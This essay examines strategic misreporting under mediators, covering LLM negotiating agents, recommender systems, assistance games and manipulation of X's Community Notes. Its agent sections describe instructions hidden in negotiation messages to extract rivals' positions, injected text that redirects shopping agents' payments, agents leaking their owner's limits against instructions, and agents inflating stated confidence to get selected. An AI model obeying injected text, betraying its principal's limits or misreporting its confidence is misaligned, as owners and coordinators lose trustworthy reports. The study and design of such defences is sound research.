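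The objection is most serious when someone already has a right to the outcome they want. Suppose a landlord would save $200 by turning off a tenant's heating, and the tenant values the heating at $500. VCG keeps the heating on but charges the tenant $200, because the landlord would have saved that money without the tenant's report. The tenant pays for something they were already entitled to under the lease. A fixed offer that the tenant can refuse without paying avoids this. For example, the landlord could offer $150 to end the heating early, and the tenant could decline and keep the heating on.

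## Negotiating agents that can be steered by what they read

If a bike's price is fixed at $50, the seller can either sell at $50 or not sell, and has no reason to lie. But if a language model applies the rule, and a moving paragraph about the bike's history leads it to raise the price to $60, the seller could also sell at $60 and has a reason to write such paragraphs. The proof that fixed prices are strategy-proof is still correct, but it doesn't apply to this mediator because the price now depends on what the seller writes.

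Let Mᵢ be the set of reports the designer planned for, and Mᵢ⁺ the set of everything person i can do that affects the result, including their choice of words, the speed of their replies and any text addressed to the model itself. Person i's real menu is

{ g(mᵢ, m₋ᵢ) : mᵢ in Mᵢ⁺ },

where g is the rule the system actually follows and m₋ᵢ is what the others do. Since Mᵢ⁺ includes all of Mᵢ, this menu contains everything the designer had in mind and possibly more. The menu principle limits how much a strategy-proof mechanism can offer someone, as *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) points out. If there are four plans and someone gets their third choice, their menu can hold at most two plans. One sentence that would bring about their second choice is enough to make the mechanism manipulable.

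Gibbard's theorem on game forms covers these extra moves because it allows strategies of any kind, but the proofs that particular rules are strategy-proof assume that people can only submit a number or a ranking.

### A competition between negotiating agents

For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for AI negotiators. Every agent bargained with every other over a chair, a lease and a job offer, in about 120,000 negotiations altogether. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated OpenAI model, so they differed only in their instructions.

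Another model scored each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached deals more often, and they earned more points overall when there were several issues to trade. However, they earned fewer points than colder agents in the deals they reached. Dominant agents earned more from their deals but created less total value for the two sides.

The agent that claimed the most value for itself hid instructions in its messages to make other agents reveal their bargaining positions. It ranked in the 4th percentile for the other side's satisfaction, which counted towards the final ranking. The agent with the best combined results prepared at length before each negotiation and had safeguards to keep its plans private. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for the other side's satisfaction. Other agents gave the satisfaction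 scores, though these scores correlated moderately with people's (r = 0.54).

Leaks like these give owners a reason to lie to their own agents. A seller whose true minimum is $40 may be safer telling the agent it is $55, because the agent can't reveal the real figure if it was never told.

Some agents reveal their owner's limit without being manipulated. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had small OpenAI models bargain over a house. The seller would accept as little as $225,000, and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. When selling, several of the models often revealed their minimum early, against their instructions. Some still did so when the two sides could exchange only numbers. With GPT-4.1-mini on both sides, the median price was $225,000 with or without free text, while people settled at $230,000. Removing free text therefore doesn't protect an owner whose agent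 chooses its numbers badly.

### How newer models handle hidden instructions

Newer models resist hidden instructions much better, though not perfectly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to misdirect 13 models. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Robustness depended more on a model's family and training than on its general ability.

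Later models did better still. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. None succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios with browser agents. Anthropic describes its later Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external test of this kind. OpenAI has said prompt injection may never be fully solved.

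None of these tests involved bargaining. A message that shifts a price by a few dollars may be harder to catch than one that makes an agent do something plainly harmful.

### Magentic Marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated market to study AI agents on both sides of a sale. In the larger version of the market, 100 assistant agents shop for customers among 300 businesses, which have their own agents. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating. The assistant searches for businesses, messages them, and pays for one of the proposals it receives. The customer gets the value of the order minus its price only if the order meets every requirement. When the search returned the three best matches, the strongest models came close to the highest possible customer welfare.

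The assistants took the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 100% in some conditions. Even GPT-4.1, at its most balanced, chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

Position in the search results mattered much less. When three businesses were identical, GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position in the list about equally often. The small model Qwen3-4B was an exception, choosing the third-listed restaurant 57.1% of the time and the third-listed contractor 66.7%.

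Taking the first proposal does no harm if all the proposals are equally good, but it seems to have hurt customers when there were more businesses to choose from. Raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced their welfare by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the assistants contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted poor early proposals. In such a market, a business may gain more by answering quickly than by lowering its price.

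The team also let some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions, including fake awards, false claims of popularity, scare stories about rivals and instructions aimed at the assistant. They measured how many payments, out of a possible 3, a manipulative business received on average.

| Assistant's model | Effect of the manipulation |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Virtually none from any tactic |
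| GPT-4.1 | Payments mostly stayed below 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Payments mostly stayed below 1, but rose to 1.6 for restaurants using the strongest embedded instructions |
| GPT-4o | Embedded instructions often redirected all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | Embedded instructions often redirected all payments, and fake awards and popularity claims also worked |

The order of search results still affects newer models' answers when they run their own searches. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) compares ten models' answers when two conflicting documents swap places on the first page of results. The swap had a detectable effect on nine models, of between 7.6 and 66 percentage points. When the models received every document in full at the start, nine of the ten showed no detectable effect. Opus 5 never adopted the wrong answer after opening the document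 that supported the right one, but did so 43% of the time when it had not opened that document. Much of the order effect therefore seems to come from models ending their search too early.

Order may matter less when a mediator can read both sides' messages together. In *Silent Arbitration* (2026), models received conflicting instructions from two people of equal standing. When a model leaned towards one side, it favoured the person who came first in only 52.5% of cases.

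### What a phrase or a number is worth

Praise that nobody can check also sways agents. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) reports that agents picked a software tool about 43 percentage points more often when its description included such praise. A warning in the agents' instructions helped with only one of five models.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much money such phrases are worth. They showed shopping agents two matched products, added a sentence such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" to one of them, and raised its price until the agents chose it only half the time. Six of the phrases were worth between 1.6% and 21.4% of the price, even though each won at least 95% of choices when prices were equal. With the strongest phrase, a seller could charge about $121 for $100 headphones and still win half the sales.

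This comes close to measuring epsilon, the most that someone can gain by misreporting, for one kind of message. However, most of the models tested were older, and part of the effect may be reasonable, since a product's popularity can be a sign of quality.

The other side's offers can also steer an agent. In the grocery negotiations run by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the agent that knew both sides' limits did worse than the one that knew only its own. Claude Opus 4.7 sellers that knew both limits got 28% of the available gain, while the less informed buyers got 69%. The informed agents conceded towards the ambitious offers of agents that didn't know the other side's limit. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a market with strict bidding rules, where the first offer also influenced the other side's opening offers.

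### Agents that overstate their own confidence

Agents can also misreport without outside influence, because they benefit from it. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with groups of six agents, including two that ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For each of 200 search queries, every agent proposed a result and said how likely it was to be relevant. A coordinator then used the two results with the highest stated confidence.

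When the agents learned that they would benefit from being selected, their stated confidence was 0.218 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than after a neutral request to state it again. Zhou and colleagues then added a proper score, a reward that is highest on average when an agent states its true confidence. The increase fell to 0.070, but about half of the agents that could reach the top two by exaggerating still did so.

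A proper score can't remove the incentive to exaggerate by itself. In the version used here, exaggerating by d lowers an agent's payoff by ηd² on average, where η is the weight of the score. If selection is worth b, an agent gains by exaggerating just enough to be selected, as long as b > ηd². With b = 0.1 and η = 1, an agent can profitably exaggerate by up to about 0.3. A larger η shrinks this range but never eliminates it.

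The remedy is to deduct the benefit of being selected, so that only the score is left. Zhou and colleagues tested this separately, with a tool that gave agents the expected payoff of each possible report. The average gap between stated and initial confidence was 0.325 with the score but no deduction, and 0.007 with the deduction. A version that also charged agents for their effect on the others, as VCG does, had a gap of 0.014. Because of the tool, these figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

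The deduction has to be accurate. When the platform misjudged the benefit by 5%, the version with the extra charge selected the same agents as it would have under honest reporting in only 46.5% of cases, and the simpler version did so in about 15%. The method also relies on checking later whether a result was relevant. A mediator could use it for factual claims, but no later check can show whether a buyer cared about a refund as much as they said.

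### Which faults better models could remove

If a model read every message correctly, considered all the offers together and ignored irrelevant text, nobody could gain from hidden instructions, quick replies or a good place in a list.

Fixed protocols can remove many of these faults before such a model is available. A marketplace can collect proposals until a deadline, shuffle them and show them to the assistant in full. Ordinary software can also check each deal against the owner's limit. In experiments by Erdogan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet agents tried 13 times to accept an offer that would have left them worse off than no deal, and a safeguard blocked every attempt.

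False statements about what people want would still work on a mediator that interpreted every message correctly. In the Borda example, burying plan A works because the mediator reads and counts the false ranking correctly. Better models may even make lying more reliable, because a more consistent model is easier to predict.

Factual claims that can't be checked are harder to handle. When a seller says that a bag of rice cost $1.90, the claim matters if true, so even a perfect reader can neither ignore it nor simply believe it. A receipt would settle the question, but nothing comparable can prove how much someone wants an apology.

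### Letting a model ask and a fixed rule decide

A designer can limit what the conversation influences by using the language model only to find out what each person wants and having a fixed rule choose the outcome. Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, tried this in simulated auctions where bidders want combinations of items. Their best design reached nearly efficient outcomes with a fifth as many queries as older methods. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) applies the idea to university courses, with an existing mechanism assigning the places.

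Let cᵢ be person i's conversation, τᵢ the model's way of turning it into a report, and f a strategy-proof rule. The outcome is

f(τ₁(c₁), …, τₙ(cₙ)).

The rule f receives only a report from person i, so their menu contains only options that f would have offered anyway. An accurate report gets them the best option on that menu. Answering honestly is therefore their best strategy, as long as the model turns honest answers into an accurate report. The interviews must also be separate, because a person who could influence someone else's report would have a larger menu.

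If the model interviews bidders and records their values inaccurately, they again have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a bidder values a painting at $100, the model records $90 because she speaks modestly, and the highest rival bid is $95. In a second-price auction she loses the painting, though she would gladly have paid $95 for it, so she would have done better to sound more eager. Showing her the recorded figure and letting her correct it solves the problem.

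An AI agent may not report its owner's preferences honestly, even under a strategy-proof rule. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, studied agents that sought jobs or school places for their owners. Fixed rules generally produced more stable and efficient matches than free negotiation, and the agents were honest more often than people in comparable experiments. But one strategy-proof rule didn't always produce more honesty than a manipulable one. It seems safer to have the agent record its owner's wishes than to let it choose a strategy.

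The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem still applies to this design. The fixed rule still has to be something like a posted price, a median, a random draw or VCG, with the drawbacks of whichever is used. The model also can't invent new options from what people say, because people could then gain by influencing the list. That rules out much of what the Habermas Machine does.

In *Beyond Self-Resolution*, Della Penna (2026) considers a case where free text has to influence the decision because paid advisers write it. Della Penna proposes letting advice shape the decision but basing each adviser's pay on evidence from elsewhere, such as a later audit. Let ε be the most by which an adviser's own report can shift the probability of any set of evaluation results, and L the most by which the evaluation can change their pay. The advantage of honest advice shrinks by at most 2Lε. If L is $100 and ε is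 0.02, it shrinks by at most $4. Raising the pay doesn't help, because that also raises L.

Honesty is then guaranteed to be the adviser's best strategy only if its original advantage exceeds 2Lε plus the adviser's own stake in the decision. An outside consultant may have almost no stake, but two people in a dispute usually care most about the decision, so paying them for accurate statements is unlikely to outweigh what they could gain by lying.

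## Recommenders that learn from what users do

Music and video platforms record what each user plays, skips and likes, and rarely ask anyone to rank items. They train one model on everyone's records and use it to fill each person's feed. Many use collaborative filtering, which predicts how much someone will enjoy an item from how people with similar tastes responded to it. When Ana plays a song to the end, she therefore affects her own feed, the feeds of people who resemble her, and the number of listeners the artist reaches. The recommender is a mediator whose outcome is the full set of users' feeds.

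Users report their preferences to these recommenders through their actions, and a misleading action can take effort. If a recommender measures listening time, a user who falsely wants to appear to love jazz has to listen to it, which is harder than typing the same claim into a text box. That effort could discourage lying much as VCG's charges do, but without payments.

### Assistance games with several people

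In an assistance game, a machine tries to help a person whose goals it has to infer from what the person does. A single person has no reason to mislead the machine, since they share the same goal. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies machines that serve several people, or principals, with different goals. The machine tries to maximise social welfare, while each person wants it to favour them.

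The game has two phases. Each person first acts for themselves, which demonstrates what they like, and the machine then acts for everyone. Person h's utility is

Uₕ = α · (value to h of h's own demonstration) + (1 − α) · (value to h of what the machine does).

The weight α rises with the number of demonstrations a person gives and falls with the number of times the machine acts afterwards. For example, α is small if one evening of listening shapes months of recommendations.

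When α is small enough, a demonstration is little more than a message, and Gibbard's theorems apply. Fickinger and colleagues call a mechanism straightforward if everyone has a dominant strategy. They show that, for small α, a deterministic mechanism is straightforward only if one person chooses the result or only two results are possible. If mechanisms may use chance, the straightforward ones are Gibbard's mixtures of unilateral and duple rules.

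They also used a simulation to look for cases where a person gains by misleading the machine. Two simulated people each took one 40-step path through a five-by-six grid whose squares differed in three features. The machine inferred a single set of preferences from both paths together and acted on it. The second person's weights on the three features were 0.9, 1 and 0. An honest path was best for the second person when the first person cared only about the first feature, but when the first person cared only about the third, the best path the researchers' solver could find for the second person was misleading.

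The lie works like an exaggerated opinion in the Habermas Machine, because here too the result follows the average of what people submit. People can exaggerate less through actions than through words, because a path of 40 steps can contain only a limited amount of any feature.

In another version, people repeatedly choose from a fixed set of options, and the machine records their choices but not how much they enjoy them. After T turns each, the machine counts each person's most frequent choice as a vote and picks the option with the most votes. To cast a false vote, a person must choose something other than their favourite in at least half of their turns. If the favourite is worth at most C and beats every other option by at least γ, a person who lies loses at least γT/2 and gains at most C. Honesty is therefore best whenever T exceeds 2C/γ. With C at 10 and γ at 1, that means more than 20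 turns.

This rule has no dictator and can choose among many options, yet it doesn't contradict Gibbard's theorem. The turns each person has lived through serve the same purpose as VCG's payments, since people can be assumed to prefer spending those turns on their favourite option. The rule also has to exclude people whose top two options are nearly tied, because they would lose almost nothing by lying.

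### When lying stops paying

Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) give a more general condition in a sequel, also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. They write a person's utility as

β · (value of their own demonstration) + (value of what the machine does),

so β plays the role of α/(1 − α). If all values are whole numbers from 0 to M, every mechanism is straightforward once β exceeds M. The reason is easiest to see when each person makes a single choice and has a single favourite. Choosing anything else costs at least β, and nothing the machine does in response can be worth more than M. If values need not be whole numbers, β has to exceed M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's best option and their next best.

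Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla share an office. Each listens to one genre at home, and a recommender then plays the most popular of the three genres in the office, choosing at random if there is a tie. Ben plays rock and Carla plays techno. Ana likes jazz best, then rock, and gets no value from techno. If she plays jazz at home, the three genres tie, but if she plays rock, rock wins. Let β be the number of hours she listens at home for each hour of music in the office.

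| Ana's value per hour for jazz, rock, techno | Office value if she plays jazz | Office value if she plays rock | Cost at home of each hour of rock | Lying pays if β is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 0 | 6.33 | 9 | 1 | 2.67 |
| 10, 7, 0 | 5.67 | 7 | 3 | 0.44 |
| 10, 5, 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Never pays |

The general condition would require β above 10, because it has to cover every possible rule and everything the others might do. Here a β of 2.67 is enough even in the first row. But if three weeks of listening at home set the office music for a year, β is only about 0.06, and the lies in the first two rows are both worthwhile. If Ana liked jazz and rock equally, she could switch to rock without losing anything, and no value of β would make one choice always best for her.

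A moderate β still helps. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that, when three voters choose among three options by this rule and each person's values add up to 1, the share of possible sets of values that give a person reason to vote strategically falls from one third when β is 0 to one ninth when β is 1. In their grid simulation, however, the strategic person became honest only when β was above about 100.

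The paper applies the idea to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from users' messages, and within a day pranksters had taught it to make racist comments. The paper argues that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where writing such messages has consequences for the writer.

Even honest people's actions may reveal too little about their preferences. Like random dictatorship, a machine that learns only people's favourites misses compromises that are nobody's first choice. Fickinger and colleagues suggest a machine that grants each person each option only once, so that people choose options in order of preference. With m options, its worst-case distortion grows no faster than √(m log m).

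### Shaping your own feed

If people care only about their own feeds, a recommender can give each person their favourite items. That rule is strategy-proof and efficient, and it has no dictator. The impossibility theorems don't apply because no one has preferences about what anyone else sees. If the platform also wants people to enjoy their feeds, no one's interests conflict.

Users may still adapt their behaviour because the recommender draws the wrong conclusions from it. In an example from *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023), a user enjoys a few unusual comedy videos but avoids clicking on them, because the platform would take the clicks as a sign of interest in a broader category. Both the user and the platform are better off than if the user had clicked on everything they liked.

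*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment testing whether people behave this way. The researchers built a music player, recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657 of them. Each participant had two five-minute listening sessions. The researchers told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and told the other half only that the study was about the general population's tastes. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest nothing new. The player actually chose songs at random throughout, so differences in behaviour could not come from differences in the music.

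People who thought likes mattered most to the algorithm used the like and dislike buttons 11.7 times on average, versus 6.4 for those who thought listening time mattered most. Expecting personal recommendations led people to give 3.6 more likes and dislikes and make 3 more quick skips. They also spent less time on each song, as if they were sorting through the music to teach the algorithm.

Pressing a button more often is not necessarily lying, and the experiment did not measure whether the extra effort would have improved recommendations. Some participants did describe sending false signals. One gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted more punk. When asked about platforms they use in daily life, about 47% described adapting their behaviour to influence recommendations. That figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers and its results varied considerably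 between runs.

Participants' comments also show how people can mislead a recommender with little inconvenience to themselves. Liking a song takes one click, whatever the listener thinks of it. One participant said they sometimes left the room while YouTube played something, so that the algorithm couldn't work out their tastes. A recommender can't discourage misleading behaviour by measuring playing time, because users don't have to listen to what they play.

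In *Recommending to Strategic Users*, Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023) surveyed 100 TikTok users in the United States and found that nearly 60% took steps to curate their feeds. About 30% said they would behave differently if the app had a private mode that recorded nothing. Some said they would watch things they enjoyed but didn't want filling their feeds.

The same paper models how this can hurt minorities even when the platform and its users have the same goals. Suppose there are three kinds of video: majority, mainstream and minority. Majority users like all the majority videos, 90% of the mainstream ones and none of the minority ones. Minority users like 90% of the mainstream and minority videos and none of the majority ones. The platform first shows everyone a random mixture, then recommends one kind to each user based on what that user watched. Users care twice as much about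 the second phase as the first.

Minority users then watch every minority video, including those they dislike, and skip all the mainstream ones. A minority user who watched some mainstream videos and happened to see no minority ones would look like a majority user. Skipping the mainstream videos protects against this, but they miss videos they would probably have enjoyed. This loss falls on people with unusual tastes and doesn't stop them from misleading the recommender.

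Their behaviour also affects others through the shared model. If minority users exaggerate, the model represents the whole group's tastes as narrower than they are. Haupt and colleagues prove that, with two types of user, each member of such a group would be at least as well off if the other members behaved naturally.

One of their remedies is for the platform to promise that watching mainstream videos will not affect later recommendations. Minority users could then enjoy those videos without reducing the range of feeds they could get later. But the platform would have less evidence about each user, and in this example its later recommendations would get worse. The other remedies are to give minorities extra weight in the model and to choose more informative videos for the first phase. Recommending mainstream videos to everyone would remove the incentive altogether, and everyone would still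 like 90% of what they saw, but the feed would no longer be personal.

Ordinary controls can be hard to use on a real platform. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with automated accounts in the TikTok app, repeated five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. Some accounts showed interest in a topic, then spent the next 200 videos either skipping those on the topic or marking them "Not Interested". Both methods reduced the amount of the topic in the feed, and the "Not Interested" button usually worked better. But users can reach that button only through the share menu or a long press.

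When accounts started watching the topic again, it often came back to dominate their feeds, especially with cooking and fitness. Someone trying to give up a type of video may therefore have to keep skipping videos that tempt them. Honestly reporting what they want in the long run then takes more effort in the moment than giving in to the habit.

People can also retrain a recommender without meaning to. Luo (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that showed users sleep reminders to reduce late-night viewing. Late-night engagement instead rose by 14.75%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment ended. Luo attributes this to the campaign exposing a strong demand for the content it promoted, after which the algorithm adjusted its recommendations to match. The study shows on a live platform how a change in what users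 do can alter what the model recommends, even when they are not acting strategically.

### Competing for shared exposure

People's interests conflict once they care about what others see. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) cites research on TikTok users who followed accounts and shared their videos to counter what they saw as the suppression of marginalised identities. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) reports a survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 of whom had engaged with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds.

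If a platform has one prominent slot that every user sees and at least three items that could fill it, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies directly. Personal feeds have many slots, but still a limited number, so an item can usually gain exposure only if others lose it. A user may want different items in different people's feeds, in which case giving each person their own favourite does not satisfy everyone. Recommenders give up strategy-proofness here to learn from everybody's behaviour.

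Coordinated misreporting can nevertheless benefit some people without harming anyone. Fedorova and colleagues model a recommender that keeps only the strongest patterns in a table of users' ratings, because it can't explore every combination of user and item. Suppose 100 people value a popular book at 1 and a niche book at 0, while four people value them the other way round. Each pattern's strength is a singular value of the table, which here equals the square root of the number of people in the group, so the popular pattern has a strength of 10 and the niche one 2. If the recommender ignores any pattern with a strength of 3 or less, everyone gets the popular book, including the four who don't want it.

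Now suppose 40 of the 100 rate the niche book 0.5. The strength of the second pattern rises to about 3.1, so the recommender keeps it. The four niche readers get their book, and everyone else still gets the popular one, which they rated higher. But if all 100 did this, the second pattern's strength would fall to about 1.8. Liking the niche book would then look like part of the mainstream taste, and the four readers would get the popular book again. The group therefore has to coordinate how many people take part and how high they rate the book.

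Fedorova and colleagues also tested the idea with data from the book site Goodreads. They trained a small language model to recommend books, then retrained it after simulating a campaign by 80% of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular titles. Each of these readers added one of ten niche books to their shelf, along with some earlier books by the same authors. Recommendations improved significantly for the niche readers the campaign was meant to help, and the model's overall accuracy changed very little.

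Fans who promote an artist are more likely to take exposure from other artists. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024), a simulated group of fans adds the same new song to playlists they control. The experiment used a million Spotify playlists and a model released by the music service Deezer. The model learns which songs tend to follow others and recommends songs to continue a playlist. Before the fans acted, 80% of its recommendations went to 10% of the artists.

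The most effective method for small groups was to put the new song directly after the least common song in each playlist. A rare song appears in few other playlists, so a single example of what follows it can have a large effect. A group controlling 0.025% of the playlists achieved an amplification of up to 25, meaning the model recommended its song for up to about 0.6% of other playlists. That was 40 times as many recommendations as the average for songs with the same number of appearances. Placing the song at random achieved nothing for a group of about this size.

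Fans can do this without inside information. A group with 1% of the playlists could achieve more than 85% of the full effect by using public Spotify streaming counts to guess which songs were rare. Fans also have little reason to hold back, because each adds only one song, which they probably like, to a playlist that averages 66 songs.

The simulated campaigns did little damage to other artists. The lost recommendations were spread across songs at every level of popularity, and even when a group controlled more than 3% of the playlists, the new song displaced a relevant one less than 15% of the time. But only one group campaigned in each simulation, and no real fans took part. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that popular artists, or anyone who controls many playlists, could use the same method. If every artist's fans campaigned, much of the advantage might cancel out, and artists without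 organised fans would lose exposure.

Much of the fans' influence comes from the cut-off at the end of the recommendation list. A song that just makes the list gets recommended and the next one doesn't, so fans gain most by putting their song where a few extra examples are enough to get it onto the list. A recommender could instead draw songs at random in proportion to how often they follow the songs already playing. Putting the new song after a rare one would then give it a large share of very few recommendations, and putting it after a common one would give it a small share of many. The total would be about the same, so fans would gain little by choosing the position carefully. As with a chatbot that answers in proportion to the votes, the drawback would be more recommendations that suit only a few people.

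## Community Notes: a ranking that needs agreement across camps

Community Notes is the fact-checking system on the social network X. Volunteers called contributors write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and they rate each other's notes. A note appears under the post for everyone only if contributors who usually disagree rate it helpful. Researchers call this approach bridging-based ranking. The system finds these notes with the same technique that recommenders use to work out from people's ratings which items suit which people.

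The system began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still Twitter. An early version showed a note if 84% of its ratings were favourable, which any large, organised group could exploit. The bridging algorithm replaced this rule.

### How the algorithm scores a note

Contributors rate a note Helpful (1), Somewhat Helpful (0.5) or Not Helpful (0). Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe how the algorithm models the rating that user u gives note n:

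r̂ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

- μ is the general tendency of contributors to rate notes as helpful.
- iᵤ is how lenient this particular rater is.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a single axis of opinion. Their product is positive when both are on the same side.
- iₙ is the note's intercept, the helpfulness that leniency and viewpoint don't explain. This is the note's score.

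Nobody tells the algorithm what anyone's politics are. It searches for the values that best fit all the ratings at once, a technique called matrix factorisation, by minimising the sum over all ratings of

(r − r̂)² + 0.15(μ² + iᵤ² + iₙ²) + 0.03(fᵤ² + fₙ²).

The last two terms penalize large values. The penalty on the note's score is five times the penalty on positions, so the algorithm attributes support to a shared viewpoint where possible. Notes that score at least 0.40 are rated Helpful and appear on X. Those with very low scores are rated Not Helpful, and the rest stay at Needs More Ratings.

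According to an older version of Community Notes' documentation, *Contributor helpfulness scores*, the algorithm first scores the notes provisionally, then scores them again using only contributors with at least ten ratings. At least 66% of these contributors' early ratings must also match the status the notes eventually received. In the data Wojcik's team used, this test and a similar one for note writers removed about half of the raters.

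### Why one camp's support is not enough

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for a note's score when the raters' positions are already known. Suppose ten people rate a note, and the algorithm has placed them in two camps at +0.5 and −0.5. The scores below use typical values for the other terms (0.17 each for μ and iᵤ).

| Raters | Ratings | Score | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
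| Five from each camp | All Helpful | 0.57 | Yes |
| Ten from one camp | All Helpful | 0.28 | No |
| Five from each camp | One camp Helpful, the other Not Helpful | 0.14 | No |
| Five from each camp | Seven Helpful, three Not Helpful | 0.31 | No |

The algorithm in effect fits a straight line to the ratings, plotted against the raters' positions. The score is the line's height at position 0, so it estimates how helpful a neutral person would find the note. When all the support comes from one camp, the penalties favour a sloping line, and the algorithm attributes most of the support to viewpoint. Adding supporters at the same position can't raise the score above 0.30, so ballot stuffing by one camp fails.

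### Each rating also says something about the rater

Suppose X knew everyone's camp and showed a note whenever most raters in each camp voted to show it. For a single note, this rule would be strategy-proof for the same reason that a majority vote between two options is.

But X has to infer the camps from the ratings, so each rating is both a vote on a note and evidence of where the rater stands. Contributors who rated some notes against their own views could come to look neutral or like members of the other camp. Their support for a note their own side wanted would then be mistaken for agreement across camps. If just one of the ten supporters in the table's second row appeared to be at −0.5, the note's score would rise from 0.28 to 0.49.

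The filter on raters' records creates another incentive to misreport. Contributors who often disagree with the eventual consensus lose their influence, even if they are right. To protect their influence, contributors can rate notes they care little about the way they expect others to rate them.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to the system as a whole. Two proposed notes allow four outcomes, since X could show either one, both or neither, and no contributor is a dictator. Gibbard's version for game forms then implies that some contributors, with some preferences, have no way of rating that is best regardless of how others rate. Resistance to ballot-stuffing doesn't contradict this, because it rules out only one kind of manipulation.

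The theorem assumes that contributors may have any wishes, such as wanting one note to appear only if another doesn't. If they judged each note separately, a separate vote on each note could be strategy-proof. Community Notes would still be manipulable, because a Not Helpful rating can sometimes raise a note's score, as Selvam and colleagues prove. Suppose an eleventh person, at position +1, joins ten supporters at +0.5. A Helpful rating from this person raises the note's score from 0.28 to 0.33, but a Not Helpful rating raises it to 0.50, because the line then slopes up towards the centre, as though neutral people would like the note even more. X's other safeguards would stop this note, which has no support from the other camp.

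Blocking a note is simpler. When the two camps are equally represented, as in the table, the score is (average rating − 0.34)/1.15, so a note needs an average rating of at least 0.8. Three Not Helpful ratings out of ten are enough to block it, whichever camp they come from. A contributor who finds a note accurate but doesn't want it under their candidate's post can rate it Not Helpful, which is honest about whether they want it shown but false about whether it is helpful. Abstaining can also block a note, because if one whole camp doesn't rate the note, the score stays at 0.28 however much the other camp likes it.

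### How much could coordinated raters achieve?

Selvam and colleagues, who include members of X's team, tested the first kind of manipulation in simulations using the public data up to January 2025, which contained 1.85 million notes and 127 million ratings. They found that simulated accounts could reach positions across most of the axis by choosing how they rated notes. They then calculated how many ratings from such accounts would push a recent note over the threshold.

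Fewer than ten ratings were enough to lift up to 10.7% of the notes with below-median scores above the threshold, and up to 31.6% of all notes below it. No note that scored under −0.05 could be lifted this way. A handful of hostile ratings could also take down many notes that X was already showing. These figures cover only the core formula, without X's other safeguards. They also leave out other people's reactions, although a note that appears on X attracts new raters who may vote it down.

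In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied blocking by running X's published algorithm on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. Because the data were simulated, they knew which notes were really helpful. Even when every rater was honest, the algorithm usually missed more than 40% of the helpful notes. The main cause seems to be that each person rates few notes. In a smaller test where everyone rated every note, the algorithm missed only 1.3%.

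Truong's team then added bad raters who marked down helpful notes that leaned a particular way. When these raters made up about 20% of the total, the algorithm showed none of the helpful notes they targeted, while other notes were almost unaffected. If the honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, bad raters could suppress nearly all the targeted notes with as little as 5% of the total. When bad raters marked down every helpful note, the system collapsed at about 12%. Above that share, they shifted the consensus, so the filter based on raters' records no longer caught them.

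Truong's team drew on data from more than 1.1 million raters, so five per cent of X's raters would be more than 55,000 people. Suppressing a whole category of notes would therefore take a big organisation, but Selvam's results suggest that a campaign against a single note needs far fewer people.

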